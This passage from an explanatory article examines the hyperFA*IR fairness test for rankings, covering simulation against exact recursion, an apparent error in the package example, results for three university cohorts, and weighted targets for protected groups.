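For 90% confidence, β is 0.1 and ln 20 is about 3.0. An error of at most 0.001 then requires 3.0 / 0.000002, or about 1.5 million shuffles. (The paper prints the logarithm as 2.3, but its final figure is correct.)

This is more than most operators need, because the inequality covers every value of α at once. For α = 10% alone, the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives about 240,000 shuffles for the same precision.

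Very small fairness scores are harder to estimate. Golikov, Sukhov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm* that estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ by plain simulation takes about 10¹⁰ samples, even if a typical error as large as the probability itself is acceptable. This hardly matters when deciding whether a score is below 10%, but it would matter when comparing two extremely skewed lists.

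### Is simulation cheaper?

Simulation is preferable to FA\*IR's exact correction only for very long lists, according to the team's formulas compared earlier. Raising N from one million to 1.5 million moves the break-even point, where N = k log k, from about 60,000 places to nearly 100,000, again ignoring constant factors.

The measured times for 2,000 places favour simulation much more strongly, at 37 seconds against 47 minutes for the FA\*IR code. But with 100,000 shuffles, the inequality allows an error of about 0.004. Reducing that to 0.001 would take fifteen times as many shuffles, or about nine minutes if the time grows in proportion. That is still five times faster than the FA\*IR code, but an efficient program for the exact method should be faster than both.

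*hyperFA\*IR* gives another reason for simulating, which is that an exact calculation would be "infeasible" for the hypergeometric test because each draw depends on the earlier ones. But the next draw depends only on how many protected candidates have already appeared, not on their order. The place-by-place method for the binomial test therefore still works. Let S(c) be the chance that a shuffled list has passed so far and has c protected candidates in its first i places. At the next place it becomes

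S(c) · (n − n_p − i + c) / (n − i) + S(c − 1) · (n_p − c + 1) / (n − i)

and the program sets it to zero for counts below the minimum. The only change from the binomial version is that the fractions replace 1 − p and p.

Statisticians have used calculations of this kind for decades. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. If they do, every way of interleaving the two sets is equally likely, which is also how *hyperFA\*IR* defines a fair ranking. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (Viehmann, 2021) uses a similar recursion to calculate the share of interleavings that go outside given limits at some point, which corresponds to the failure probability here. Golikov and colleagues trace the exact method for this test to a 1958 publication by Hodges and give its complexity as O(mn) for groups of size m and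 n.

For a ranking of 2,000 people split evenly between two groups, the calculation takes about a million steps per significance level, or 20 million for a search over twenty levels. Simulating 1.5 million shuffles would take 3 billion steps.

Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) provide an even closer match in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications*. They also correct a test that applies at many points at once, using either simulation or an exact recursion. With a single sample and the binomial distribution, the recursion took 0.6 seconds for 250 values and 10 seconds for 1,000, while the simulation took 10 and 75 seconds with only 10,000 draws. For two samples of equal size, they replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric one and note that the recursion is no more complex.

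With many samples, however, the number of combinations grows very quickly, and Säilynoja and colleagues recommend simulation instead. This is the better argument for the shuffling method. The *hyperFA\*IR* software handles only two groups so far, but Complexity Science Hub reports that the team is working on a model for several groups.

A bigger obstacle for a busy platform is that a hypergeometric table, unlike a binomial one, depends on the exact size and makeup of the pool, so almost every search would need a new table. This is no problem for a university that ranks one group of applicants a year, and the binomial test is usually accurate enough for a search with a huge pool.

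### The software

The team's Python package, hyperfair, can test rankings for under-representation, over-representation or both, and can reorder those that fail. According to pepy.tech's *hyperfair*, the latest version is 0.1.3, from June 2025. People who don't program can upload a ranking to Complexity Science Hub's website *Ranks of Disparity*, test it and explore possible improvements.

The introductory example on the *hyperFA\*IR* package page seems to contain an error. It tests a list of ten people in which the five protected people rank fifth, seventh, eighth, ninth and tenth. The page gives a score of 0.023, but ten of the 252 possible arrangements have a lowest test value as low as this list's, so the score should be about 0.040.

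Rounding may be the cause. The list reaches its lowest value, 5/210, at both the fourth and sixth places. If the program stored these as two slightly different numbers, it would count only the six arrangements that reach the smaller one, giving 6/252, or 0.024. The list fails at α = 10% either way, but an error of this size could change the result for a list closer to the threshold.

### Three groups of students

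*hyperFA\*IR* applies the test to students at an elite university where a government scholarship programme had recently increased admissions from low-income families. It ranks three cohorts by grades and tests each full ranking at α = 10%, comparing the hypergeometric model with coin tosses that stop when a group runs out.

| Cohort | Protected group | Hypergeometric result | Binomial result |
|---|---|---|---|
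| A, 56 students | Low socioeconomic status, 58% of the cohort | Unfair, score 4.11% | Unfair, with a higher score |
| B | Low socioeconomic status, 32% | Fair, score above 70% | Fair, score above 70% |
| C | Women | Unfair, score 1.68% | Fair |

In cohort A, students of low socioeconomic status were under-represented everywhere except at the very top. The corrected significance level for the 56 tests was 1.88%.

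The team used a one-sided test for cohort A because the plot showed under-representation, and a two-sided test for cohort B because the plot looked balanced. Choosing the direction after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. For a full ranking, a two-sided test at most doubles the score, because a shuffle is as likely to be skewed one way as the other. Cohort A would score at most 8.2% on a two-sided test and still fail, but by a smaller margin.

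Cohort C is the one mentioned earlier in which women were over-represented and the last places all went to men. The binomial model did not flag this because, when it fills positions by coin flips, one group often runs out before the end of the list.

This shows that the two tests can disagree on real data, but not that the ranking of cohort C was unfair. The women may have earned better grades, and neither test can show why a gap exists. Three cohorts from one university are also weak evidence of how often the tests disagree, and the data are not public, for privacy reasons.

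### Targets above the pool's share

The basic hypergeometric test can only ask whether a list reflects the pool. If 30% of applicants are women, the test cannot require 50%, whereas an operator of FA\*IR can simply set p = 0.5. *hyperFA\*IR* therefore adds a weighted version, in which each protected candidate counts as ω tickets in a lottery and each non-protected candidate as one. To give the first place to a protected candidate with a chosen probability ρ, the weight has to be

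ω = ρ / (1 − ρ) · (1 − p) / p

where p is again the group's share of the pool. For ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, ω is 2.33. In the pool of ten, the three protected applicants then have 7 tickets together, as many as the seven others. If one of them takes the first place, the remaining two have 4.67 tickets against 7, and the chance for the second place falls to 40%.

The protected share of the list therefore starts near the target on average and drifts towards the group's share of the pool. With 100 candidates, 30 of them protected, and a target of 50%, choosing each place with a fair coin uses up the protected candidates around the sixtieth place on average, and everyone after that is non-protected. With the weights, there are about 21 protected candidates in the first 50 places and about 29 in the first 80.

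The team says this avoids a bottom made up of a single group, reduces the risk of reverse discrimination, and could make affirmative action more acceptable. The weights also work in the other direction, so if a policy sets a target for women below their share of the pool, the drift brings more women into the list than the coin would.

The gain at the bottom is modest, though. In the example, the last twenty places still average only one or two protected candidates, compared with six in an unweighted shuffle. The weights spread the imbalance over more of the list, but with any method, extra protected candidates at the top have to come from further down.

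The drift also makes the list miss its target. An operator who asked for 50% and selects 50 people would get about 21 protected candidates on average instead of 25, and the test would accept somewhat fewer because it allows for random variation. This is a serious drawback if a law sets a minimum for protected candidates among those selected. A larger weight can correct the average, but getting 25 in the first 50 would require an ω of about 4.1, which raises the chance of a protected candidate in first place to 63%.

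Complexity Science Hub also makes a legal argument for the approach, calling it a legitimate way to promote diversity after US Supreme Court rulings limited fixed quotas in university admissions. But giving members of one group a weight of 2.33 still treats applicants differently because of their group, so it is unclear whether a court would accept it more readily than a quota.
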